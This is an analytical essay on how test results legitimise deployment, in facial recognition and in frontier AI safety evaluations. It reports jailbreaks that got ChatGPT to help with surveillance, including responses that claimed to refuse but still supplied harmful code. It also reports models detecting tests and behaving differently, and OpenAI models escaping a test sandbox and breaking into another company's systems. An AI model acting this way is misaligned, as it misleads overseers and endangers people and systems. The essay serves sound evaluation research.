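Some of the people who measured error also asked about use. Buolamwini and Gebru helped write *Saving Face*, which recommends that an audit begin by "questioning the ethical use case of the product itself". Smart is more cautious about audits in general and warns that critics who focus on particular metrics may find that the standards change.

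Testing could have helped critics of surveillance at first and weakened them later. The early results may have won over legislators and journalists who cared mainly about discrimination, and some of them may have lost interest once the best software improved. Attention to surveillance would have risen and then fallen, perhaps without dropping below its original level. Researchers could check this by tracking what the same legislators said about facial recognition over several years.

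### Other reasons facial recognition spread

Crowding out questions about use would matter less if police would have adopted facial recognition anyway, and the timeline suggests that many would have. In 2016, before *Gender Shades* or NIST's demographic study, American police could already search the faces of about half the country's adults. Lazzaro (2025), in *police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias*, also describes police adopting other AI tools, including voice analysis said to detect fraud and systems that connect every camera in a town. Their demand for surveillance tools therefore doesn't depend only on one product's test scores.

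British police have also wanted facial recognition for reasons largely unrelated to good test results. Forces complained that a less biased search threshold gave them fewer leads, and British Transport Police extended a live trial that had found nobody. Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) reports that by February 2026 ten forces owned live systems and used them regularly.

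Politicians have their own reasons to support live facial recognition. The University of Reading reported that in early 2026 the British government planned to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to 50 and spend £26 million on a national system. Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, cited 1,700 arrests by the Metropolitan Police. The government announced the plan before its consultation on police use had closed, without waiting for the public's answers about error or purpose.

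Searching faces is also cheap, as the ACLU's $12.33 test showed, and police already own large collections of custody photographs. Research helps developers make more of these products. *You Still See Me* (2024) cites an analysis of computer vision papers which found that the vast majority focused on extracting data about people's bodies and movements. The analysis also found that patents based on this research contributed to surveillance systems.

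Many Americans accepted police use of facial recognition before its errors had become rare. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2019), 56% trusted police to use it responsibly, although the best-known audits by then had been unfavourable. In an interview quoted by Futurism, Castro suggested that people also accepted the technology because they had grown used to unlocking their phones with their faces. In Britain, the Home Office survey found that support for police use ranged from 81% among people who trusted the police completely to 30% among those who did not trust them at all. This difference doesn't prove that trust causes support, but it is much larger than any effect of accuracy in Kugler's experiment.

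Critics also chose which arguments to put first. A campaigner who cared more about surveillance could still lead with bias because it was the easier case to make. This would be a tactical choice rather than a sign of overlooking the issue of surveillance, but it would not have been possible without test results.

Critics have continued to raise concerns about use as error rates have fallen. In its response to the 2026 consultation, JUSTICE asked for a legal framework based on "purpose and function" that covers any tool police use to identify, monitor or profile people.

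The British government has a working standard for bias but none for proportionality. This could be because officials spent time on error that they would otherwise have used to develop a proportionality standard. But error is also easier to measure and agree about, so the imbalance could also have arisen without any crowding out.

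## The same question in tests of general-purpose AI models

Facial recognition software has one main function, so a police force can list its intended uses before buying it. General-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer for almost anyone who signs up. Their developers cannot list every use in advance, but they still have to decide whether to release each model, and they publish test results when they release one.

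Some of these results come from reliability evaluations, which could legitimize a release much as accuracy tests legitimized facial recognition. Others come from tests for dangerous abilities, which have few counterparts in facial recognition testing.

### Scores at release

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers release each major model with a scorecard of headline results from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The benchmarks cover truthfulness, offensive language, bias and how consistently the model refuses harmful requests. Developers often present the scores as signs of progress on safety.

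The scores measure real benefits, since most people are better off with a model that invents fewer facts. But correct answers also help a fraudster, just as accurate software helps a police force with a watchlist of protesters. A model that treats groups equally could still do harm, for example by writing equally convincing scam messages for victims of every race and sex.

Refusal tests are more relevant to misuse, but they cover only requests the testers considered harmful. A request to design a camera network for a city centre looks like ordinary engineering, no matter who makes it.

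Some developers have offered reliability scores as evidence about larger dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's plan for managing "systemic risk". The plan's list of available public benchmarks includes TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. The company admitted that few public benchmarks directly target the most serious risks. The reviewers gave the company 0% for setting measurable risk thresholds.

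### How closely safety scores track capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, investigated whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond how capable a model is. They first collected 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary capability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then combined each model's results into one score:

capability score = Σ wⱼ × zⱼ, summed over every test j.

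Here zⱼ is the model's result on test j, rescaled so that all the tests have the same average and spread. Ren and colleagues chose the weights wⱼ using principal component analysis, a statistical method, so that the combined score separates the models as much as possible. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, 0 that there is no relationship, and −1 that the order is reversed.

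| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | Stereotypes, when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around refusals | −0.31 |
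| BBQ, ambiguous | Stereotypes, when the text does not contain the answer | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability score captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, which implies a correlation of about 0.84 between the score and a typical capability test. TruthfulQA is therefore almost as good a measure of general capability as a test designed for that purpose. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely correlated with capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

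The same increase in capability that improved TruthfulQA scores also gave models more knowledge useful for biological weapons. A developer that published only the TruthfulQA score would report the benefit of that increase and leave out the added risk. The facial recognition case is very similar, since the same improvement helps police find both robbers and protesters.

Bias fits the pattern less well, because most of the bias benchmarks correlated only weakly with capability. A developer therefore can't assume its next model will be less biased just because it is more capable.

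The disambiguated version of BBQ was an exception. Its text contains the answer, so a model can do well by reading carefully. The benchmark's creators included this version as a comparison, not as a measure of bias, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result, according to Ren and colleagues. The creators' caveats, like NIST's warnings about its face recognition benchmarks, did not determine how other people used the score.

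A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a truthful model is better for its users whatever made it truthful. But the score is weak evidence of any special effort on safety. The study's exact figures are dated, since its models included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

Later research suggests that the link with capability depends on how testers calculate the score. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act using software tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model classifies records of what agents did as safe or unsafe. Models' results on a general knowledge test had a correlation of 0.71 with a score that gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 with the share of safe records they classified correctly.

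R-Judge's headline score also has a serious flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answered "unsafe" every time would score

2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

That is higher than the results for five of the 21 models Wang and colleagues tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

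Another benchmark, AgentHarm, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that correctly recognised only 4% of R-Judge's safe records, scored as the safest of 18 models. AgentHarm's score doesn't separate refusal from failure, so a model that tries to do harm and fails can look as safe as one that refuses. Incompetence can't fully explain Llama's score, though, because Mistral-Nemo did slightly worse than Llama on science questions and scored as much less safe on AgentHarm. A buyer who relied on a single safety score could choose very different models depending on the benchmark.

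### Tests on which a high score is bad news

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, because GPT-5 could help design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Accuracy tests can't support that judgement, because they treat every increase in ability as an improvement.

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, including staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed testing directly for such abilities. They distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it tends to use its abilities harmfully. Their list of dangerous capabilities included cyberattacks, deception, manipulation, acquiring weapons, building other AI systems and spreading copies of the model.

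The basic rule in "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it behaves harmfully by itself. NPL did not assume that the police would misuse facial recognition when it tested the technology. An equivalent test would measure how many people at a demonstration the system could name, assuming that the operator wanted to identify everyone there.

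Shevlane and colleagues wanted the results to affect decisions at several stages. Before training a large model, developers would test smaller ones for early warning signs. During training, they would repeat the tests and pause if the results were worrying enough. They would then decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions, and after release they would keep watching for unexpected uses. They would also protect a dangerous model from theft.

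This approach is much broader than an accuracy test, but it covers only "extreme" harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or a comparable disruption of society. A government's use of a model to monitor a few thousand dissidents would probably fall below that level. Shevlane and colleagues also set aside risks that depend mainly on wider social and political forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. They warned that too much faith in evaluations could lead developers to release risky models "under a false sense of security".

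### How developers used the tests in 2026

Developers now publish the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes both reliability and dangerous-capability results. CB-1 and CB-2 are the company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

| Area | Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|
| Making known weapons (CB-1) | Treated as having this capability |
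| Making novel weapons (CB-2) | Below the threshold |
| Cyberattacks | At least as capable as two earlier models, with no sign of novel offensive abilities |
| Replacing the company's AI researchers | Far from able to do so |
| Usage policy, user wellbeing and bias | Broadly similar to Claude Opus 5 |
| Long conversations about tracking and surveillance | Worse than before |

The last row shows that developers sometimes publish unfavourable results. Anthropic also reported that, without its additional production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in one set of coding tests. A reader who saw only that the model was below the CB-2 threshold would not learn this. The threshold also does not cover surveillance.

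To assess weapons risks from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used automated tests, expert red teaming (in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model) and uplift trials (which measure how much the model improves people's performance). Google used a simpler method for an early version of Gemini. Vaccaro and colleagues report that it asked experts to judge whether the model could accurately answer 50 questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Accurate answers would not establish whether a person could use them to do harm.

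A high score doesn't necessarily stop a release. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. OpenAI places a model at this level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help.
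- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when a user gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI released Astra after strengthening its protections against harmful cyber actions. The case for release therefore depends on how capable the model is and whether those protections work.

Anthropic instead offers the same model in two forms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it warned that Fable 5's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that pass some requests to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those filters and initially went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. By November, organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work could apply for access to the next Mythos model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*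 (2026).

This arrangement resembles a purpose condition, because access depends partly on who the user is and what they want to do. The developer can do this because it controls the computers the model runs on. Amazon, by contrast, said it could not see what its facial recognition customers were doing.

But the filters need testing too. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's filters intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, which shows that they rarely inconvenience users but doesn't measure how many dangerous requests get past them.

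### What a failed attempt can establish

A dangerous-capability test can legitimize a release when the model fails it and the developer treats the failure as proof that the model is safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that this is a mistake because the test sets only a lower bound on the model's abilities. A model that fails a task may still be capable of it, since the testers may not have found the right way to use the model.

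The main example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. In the original test, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 5% of cases. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model, without retraining it, better tools and a better way of working through the problem. It succeeded in 71% of cases on the first attempt, and in all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A developer that treated the original 5% as the model's limit would have badly underestimated what it could do.

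Extra training can reveal abilities that a first test missed, and a model may gain a missing skill from information in the user's request. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

A failed attempt to find a dangerous ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger when the testers are better. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has the ability. If the testers would find it nine times in ten when it exists, a failure to find it lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would find it three times in ten, the chance falls only to about 15%. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has a principled way to know which kind of test they have run.

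They are more optimistic about testing for misuse than about testing whether a model might act harmfully by itself. To assess misuse, testers only need to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A developer can give testers advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training. Those advantages disappear if someone steals the model or the developer lets anyone download it. To assess a model acting alone, testers need to find nearly everything it can do, including methods no human has thought of.

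### The assumptions behind "below the threshold"

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart set out what has to be true before a developer can conclude from a failed test that an existing model lacks a dangerous ability:

- The testers have considered every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- The model could not do the dangerous task without being able to do the safer substitute that they tested.
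- The testers have drawn out the model's abilities well enough.

The substitute is necessary because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps people make a real biological weapon. But a model might fail the substitute and still succeed at the real task by another route.

Predicting that the next model will also be safe requires more assumptions. Developers hope to see warning signs, such as simpler related skills, before the dangerous ability appears. This works only if the simpler skills come first, and early enough for someone to notice them.

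Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 also depended on its earlier assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. The company reasoned partly that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Using earlier work this way is sensible, but if testers had underestimated Mythos 5.1, they could repeat the mistake with Opus 5.5.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify such assumptions, and they want outside experts to review them. They think a developer should stop if its justification is inadequate. Developers have adopted part of this idea. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents the company's argument about misaligned models as numbered claims, including "Threat modeling is sufficient". It also lists a limitation, which is that models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes.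 Critics can now challenge a particular claim instead of guessing what the company assumed. But publishing an assumption doesn't justify it, and the developer still decides whether the argument is good enough.

Developers also choose the thresholds for their own tests, as British police do for facial recognition. Anthropic updated two of its thresholds in the August report, one for automating AI research and one for developing novel weapons. The company had already moved from yes-or-no thresholds towards overall judgements of risk in February 2026, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of one of its system cards. An overall judgement can take account of more evidence and avoids treating a model just below a threshold as harmless, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to show that the company has broken its own rule.

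### Who has to prove what

When a developer's tests neither find a dangerous ability nor convincingly rule it out, whether the developer can release the model depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the model is safe, it has to add safeguards or wait, but it can release the model if critics must show that it is dangerous.

OpenAI has accepted the burden of proof in at least one case. After considering test results and expert assessments, it announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" under its framework. It warned the public without waiting for proof that the model had those capabilities.

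When a company publishes a "below the threshold" verdict, it can shift the burden of proof to anyone who disagrees, who then has to produce a dangerous result, usually without the unrestricted model, the computing budget or the details of the original tests. Even an invited assessor may depend on the company. METR (2026), a nonprofit evaluator, relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, and had ten business days for its own tests. When it assessed the next version, Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) described itself as "uncertain" but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

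The ACLU could easily disprove a claim that facial recognition was reliable, because a single false match is a visible error. Showing that a general-purpose model could help someone make a novel weapon is harder, because it requires rare expertise and publishing the proof could be dangerous.

Developers have good reasons to rely on capability tests anyway. Shevlane and colleagues point out that safety rules for food, drugs, aircraft and cars depend on assessing new products. A company's own researchers also know the model best and have the fullest access to it. OpenAI says it wrote its framework in 2023, well before models approached today's capabilities, so that it would have a plan when they did.

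They also argue that withholding a capable model from everyone means losing its benefits. Anthropic reports that its Mythos models have helped defenders secure critical software and helped scientists develop treatments. Releasing a model with filters keeps many of these benefits and blocks some misuse.

The tests do sometimes lead to caution. OpenAI strengthened Astra's protections because of its cyber results. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", explaining in its August 2026 risk report that incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Reliability tests alone would give a developer little reason to take either step. Barnett and Thiergart agree that the tests are worth running, because a demonstrated ability shows the minimum that safeguards must handle and gives governments shared evidence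 to act on. They object to making tests the main way of ensuring safety.

These companies, however, earn money from releasing models, and each judges its own results. Releasing Astra at the Critical level may have been right, but it shows that when a model crosses a threshold, a company can set new conditions instead of refusing to release it.

### ChatGPT as a surveillance assistant

Dangerous-capability tests focus on weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, so a model can pass them and still help with surveillance. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) tested this by sending ChatGPT 110 requests between March and May 2026. They used the public website without logging in and read every response.

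The requests covered seven areas, including planning camera networks, writing surveillance code, profiling individuals and spreading disinformation. Half were in plain language, and the rest were jailbreaks that used tactics such as a fictional story or a claim of official authority to get around refusals.

| Type of request | Requests | Substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 55 | 33 |
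| Jailbreak | 55 | 40 |

When the researchers added a short jailbreak phrase to the start of the 22 plain requests that had failed, ChatGPT helped with eight of them. The table can't show how much jailbreaking helps, because the two sets contained different requests.

ChatGPT was least helpful with disinformation, where it assisted with 8 of 18 requests. It was most helpful when a request combined several kinds of surveillance, assisting with 11 of 12. In response to plain requests, it outlined the hardware and software for recognising faces on 500 cameras at once, and described how to hide microphones throughout an apartment building. Three of the jailbreak responses stated a refusal but included code for a narrower, still harmful version of the task. A test that counted refusals could score these responses as safe.

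A better model would probably give a more useful design for the 500-camera system, and that improvement would raise its score on a truthfulness benchmark. It is often impossible to tell from the request alone whether the cameras are for an airport or for tracking a political movement, so refusing all such requests would block a lot of legitimate engineering.

There is some evidence of real misuse. Hussain and Vincent cite OpenAI's report that in February 2025 it banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI linked the accounts to China. The tool looked for human rights demonstrations and was meant to report them to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI could close the accounts because it could see what they were doing, but the users had already received some help.

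The study usefully shows what ChatGPT would do, but its percentages don't estimate how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general. The researchers developed the requests partly by trying them on ChatGPT, and ran each version only once. One person decided what counted as substantive help. Two AI models also judged the responses and agreed with that person 84.5% to 95.5% of the time, but one of them, Claude, had helped write the requests. OpenAI did not disclose which version of ChatGPT was answering, so nobody can repeat the test exactly.

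The study's most important gap is that it does not compare ChatGPT with a web search. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is probably available in manuals and forums. They argue that ChatGPT adds to the danger by collecting it, adapting it to the user's situation and answering follow-up questions. That is plausible, especially for someone with little technical skill, but they did not measure it, so the study is only part of a misuse assessment.

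### When security testing displaces work on bias

With general-purpose models, attention to dangerous uses can push aside work on bias, the reverse of what critics of facial recognition worried about. In February 2025, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

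This is more direct evidence of displacement than anything found in the debate over facial recognition, because the government named both the new priority and a subject that would receive less attention. But it doesn't show that security testing caused the change, since ministers may have wanted to drop work on bias for political reasons or thought that other regulators should handle it. A specialist institute can also reasonably concentrate on work that few others can do, and testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires expertise and secret information that most universities lack.

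How much is lost depends on whether anyone else tests for bias. Anthropic still includes bias tests in its system cards alongside its tests for weapons and cyberattacks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's November card, likewise has separate sections on biological threats, cybersecurity and harmlessness. But a company's test of its own model does not replace a public body's. Somebody has to keep measuring bias, because a model too weak to help with a weapon can still treat loan applicants unfairly, and Ren and colleagues' results suggest that bias won't disappear as models become more capable.

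## How evaluation programmes can avoid approving uses they never examined

Police forces and AI developers have both treated good test results as reasons to go ahead with uses the tests did not cover. Evaluation programmes can make that mistake harder by examining more than errors, and by taking some decisions about the results away from whoever wants to deploy the system. Each remedy has drawbacks, and people have tried few of them properly.

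### A failed audit can stop a deployment, but a pass cannot justify it

In *Saving Face*, Raji and colleagues argue that people can use an audit to delay or halt a deployment, but that a good result does not by itself justify deploying the system. They call their own benchmark "a very low bar not to be caught tripping over". They also object to several proposals of the time that made a moratorium depend on audit results. Such a moratorium could end once the software improved, regardless of how the police planned to use it.

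Some simple accounting shows why passing and failing should count differently:

net benefit = B − E − U

The net benefit of a system is B − E − U, where B is the benefit of using it, E is the harm from its errors and U is the harm that people do with its correct results. An accuracy test helps to estimate E. If E is larger than B, the net benefit is negative whatever U is, so a bad enough result is sufficient reason to stop. If E is zero, the net benefit is B − U, and the test doesn't measure B or U. Nobody can put exact numbers on these harms, but the argument holds without them.

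A failure matters only if the test resembles the planned use. Microsoft's 29-point gap in guessing ages, for example, is not a reason to stop its software from checking passports. A pass gives some support for approving a use once a responsible body has weighed the benefits against the possible misuse.

One objection is that developers would gain little from passing. Improving a product costs money, and if an audit can block a product but never approve it, a company may prefer to avoid audits. IBM and Kairos restricted access to their services after auditors had tested them. But bad publicity and lost sales can be enough of an incentive to improve. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ all improved their products after *Gender Shades*, which offered them no certificate, and vendors compete for NIST rankings although NIST does not certify anyone.

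The objection is strongest where customers don't know or care about test results. Buyers can change that by refusing untested products, as Britain's Home Office does for algorithms it pays for. Companies then have to pass the test to compete for the contract. The rule's main drawback is that it delays useful systems while somebody examines how people will use them.

Barnett and Thiergart propose a stricter rule for advanced AI. A developer would also have to stop if it could not justify the assumptions behind a reassuring result, and for high-risk systems those assumptions would have to hold with very high probability. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify some of these assumptions for AI that acts by itself, so their rule might stop safe projects.

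### Deciding on the purpose first

If test results arrive before anyone has discussed what the system is for, the debate starts with error rates, and the operator has already spent money on the system. Raji and colleagues want audits to start with the use case. The operator would write down whom it will look for, where, and what will happen to the people it finds. An accountable body would then decide whether that use would be acceptable if the system worked, and would pay for tests only if it approved the use.

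European and British data protection law already requires something similar. Before an organization uses personal data in a way that puts people's rights at high risk, it must assess those risks and say how it will address them. In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, Yeung and Li studied how this worked in police trials of live facial recognition in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. In the Bridges case, the Court of Appeal found South Wales Police's assessment inadequate because the force had wrongly concluded that the cameras did not interfere with the right to privacy. Yeung and Li judge that the Metropolitan Police's assessment was also poor, and fear that such assessments become a box-ticking exercise. An organization that wants to deploy a system should therefore not be the only judge of the system's purpose.

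Purposes also change after approval. Yeung and Li cite the French national DNA database, which began with people convicted of extremely serious crimes, such as the rape and murder of a child. By 2018, after successive extensions, it held nearly 3 million profiles. An approval could be limited to a stated purpose and lapse if that purpose changes. Yeung and Li also suggest that developers could limit the number of faces the software can hold. A cap is crude, since a list of 500 protesters fits under a limit of 1,000, but it would stop a short list from growing very long.

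An early review can rule out clearly unacceptable purposes, but nobody yet knows how large the benefits will be, so the same body has to look again once there is evidence from real use.

### Stating what a result does not cover

Testers usually know the limits of their work better than the people who quote it. Raji and colleagues recommend a datasheet, which lists the groups a benchmark covers and the kinds of product it suits. A datasheet for CelebSET, for example, could note that the benchmark has only two categories for gender and two for skin colour. The Federation of American Scientists likewise stated that its report on bias did not address mass surveillance.

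Such statements are quick to write but easy to leave out. IDEMIA, for example, promised customers more than NIST had tested, despite NIST's caveats. Testers could make the main limit harder to omit by putting it in the same sentence as the result. For the software in Essex, that sentence might be: "At a threshold of 55 and with 1,800 faces on the watchlist, we estimate one false alert per 57,000 passers-by, but we did not examine who is on the watchlist or what officers do after an alert." A purchaser could require suppliers to quote the whole sentence, although newspapers could still print the result without the limit.

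Publishing too much about a test can also spoil it. CelebSET's images came from a public dataset, so Raji and colleagues expected companies to train on them, after which a good score would mean little. NIST avoids this by keeping its images private, which makes its work harder for outsiders to check.

### Harm from a system that works perfectly

An accuracy test counts every correct match as a success. To check that assumption, evaluators can suppose that the system has a true positive identification rate of 100% and a false positive identification rate of zero. They would then ask, for each category on a watchlist, what police would do with the people they found, who would stay away from the area, and which other agencies could get the records.

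None of the four police forces that Yeung and Li studied set out to measure the harm the technology might do. Some of the problems in London became known only because a legal academic and a sociologist observed the deployments. Officers sometimes treated people who avoided the cameras as suspicious, or took this as evidence that the cameras were disrupting crime. But a person may lawfully want to keep their face out of a police scan, so an assessment would count the avoidance as a possible harm even if the system worked perfectly.

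This kind of assessment can become speculative, because critics and supporters can imagine extreme cases for any system, such as a future dictator using its database or a correct match finding a kidnapped child. Evaluators could require anyone who predicts a harm or benefit to name an actor, an action and a similar case. The use of American border technology to identify protesters would meet that standard.

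### Marginal risk

Somebody who wants to do harm may already have other ways of doing it. Marginal risk is the harm a system adds beyond those existing tools:

marginal risk = expected harm with the system − expected harm without it

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, applies this idea to AI models and likens it to NIST's updated guidance on misuse. It compares a harmful outcome to a gate, and an actor's access, skills, money and materials to a ladder. A state that wants a nuclear weapon starts much further up the ladder than a novice. AI can add some of the missing rungs, such as technical advice, but not others, such as uranium.

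CSIS recommends measuring six things. Evaluators could use the same list for police cameras at a protest:

| What to measure | Police cameras at a protest |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and its threshold | Police can name most people at a lawful demonstration |
| The actor and its existing resources | A force with CCTV, officers and 10,000 photographs of activists |
| The obstacle that the system removes | The work of comparing faces |
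| The change in speed, scale, reliability, secrecy or required skill | Minutes instead of years |
| The remaining obstacles | Masks, poor camera angles and legal limits |
| The possible value for defence | Finding someone who has threatened the marchers |

Without the cameras, no police force would compare a crowd of 20,000 people with 10,000 photographs by hand, because that would take 200 million comparisons, or about 28 years of full-time work at one per second. The cameras should instead be compared with what officers would really do, such as sending colleagues who know the local activists or obtaining phone records. If phone records would already identify most of the crowd, the cameras would add little risk of this outcome.

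Researchers have measured marginal risk most directly in biology. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus. Those who used an advanced AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with those who used only the internet. An odds ratio can make an effect sound larger than it is. For example, if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, rather than 47%.

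A separate trial, in which 153 people did laboratory work, found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed several stages. The models helped people write instructions, but there was no clear evidence that they helped people carry out the work. A test that only asked the model questions could not have shown this difference. Trials with people are slow and expensive, and this one used models from mid-2025, which were well out of date by late 2026. Its result also can't rule out that the models have abilities a better-trained user would draw out.

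Evaluators who consider only the risk each product adds can end up approving almost anything. Suppose police can identify 10% of the people at a demonstration, and each of ten new products adds five percentage points. An evaluator could call each increase small, but together they raise the share to 60%. Evaluators should therefore report the total risk as well as the increase.

### Pass marks and publication

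An operator who chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any result a pass. Yeung and Li argue that testers need to state in advance what a test is for and what would count as success. Germany's interior ministry did not do this for its trial at a Berlin railway station. It announced that the trial had succeeded, with 80% accuracy, although Yeung and Li report success rates between 12% and 65.8%.

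The mayor of Nice declared a three-day trial a success although only eight volunteers took part in its verification tests. Even if the software had recognised all eight, its true success rate could have been as low as 69%. A pass mark that took sample size into account would have shown that the trial was too small.

Setting a pass mark in advance would also have made it harder for British police to drop a fairer threshold after forces complained about losing leads. But the pass mark has to cover benefits as well as errors. A system that never found anyone could have met the limit on false alerts that the Home Office set for its trial at Holyhead.

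Testers need a way to change a pass mark that turns out to be bad. They could publish the result under both the old and new standards. METR (2026) did something similar when Anthropic planned to revise a risk report that METR had reviewed. METR released its original review alongside the updated one and explained the differences.

The Home Office held NPL's findings on the Police National Database for almost eight months. A fixed publication date would address such delays. Testers may need to withhold details that would help an attacker, but they can still say they have withheld something and whether it affects their conclusions.

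### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside laboratory can test a finished product without seeing how the company made it. Raji and colleagues note that their accuracy tests could not show that about 75% of the celebrities in Clarifai's list were white, compared with 37% in Microsoft's. They also cite research on tax audits in Australia and Malaysia, where companies complied better after auditors examined their internal procedures instead of only the documents they submitted.

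Some of the danger from advanced AI arises before the product is finished. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a final version shortly before release could not have caught this incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

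Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside assessors work on their premises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

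On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked inside the company for more than eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen staff and received no payment from Anthropic. METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

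Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, though METR told them so. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four developers, METR had been able to write that the redacted information was not important to its conclusions, except where noted.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

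In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo Research without prior approval, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

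Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Under one of the better terms, which Apollo Research describes in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the group can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work.

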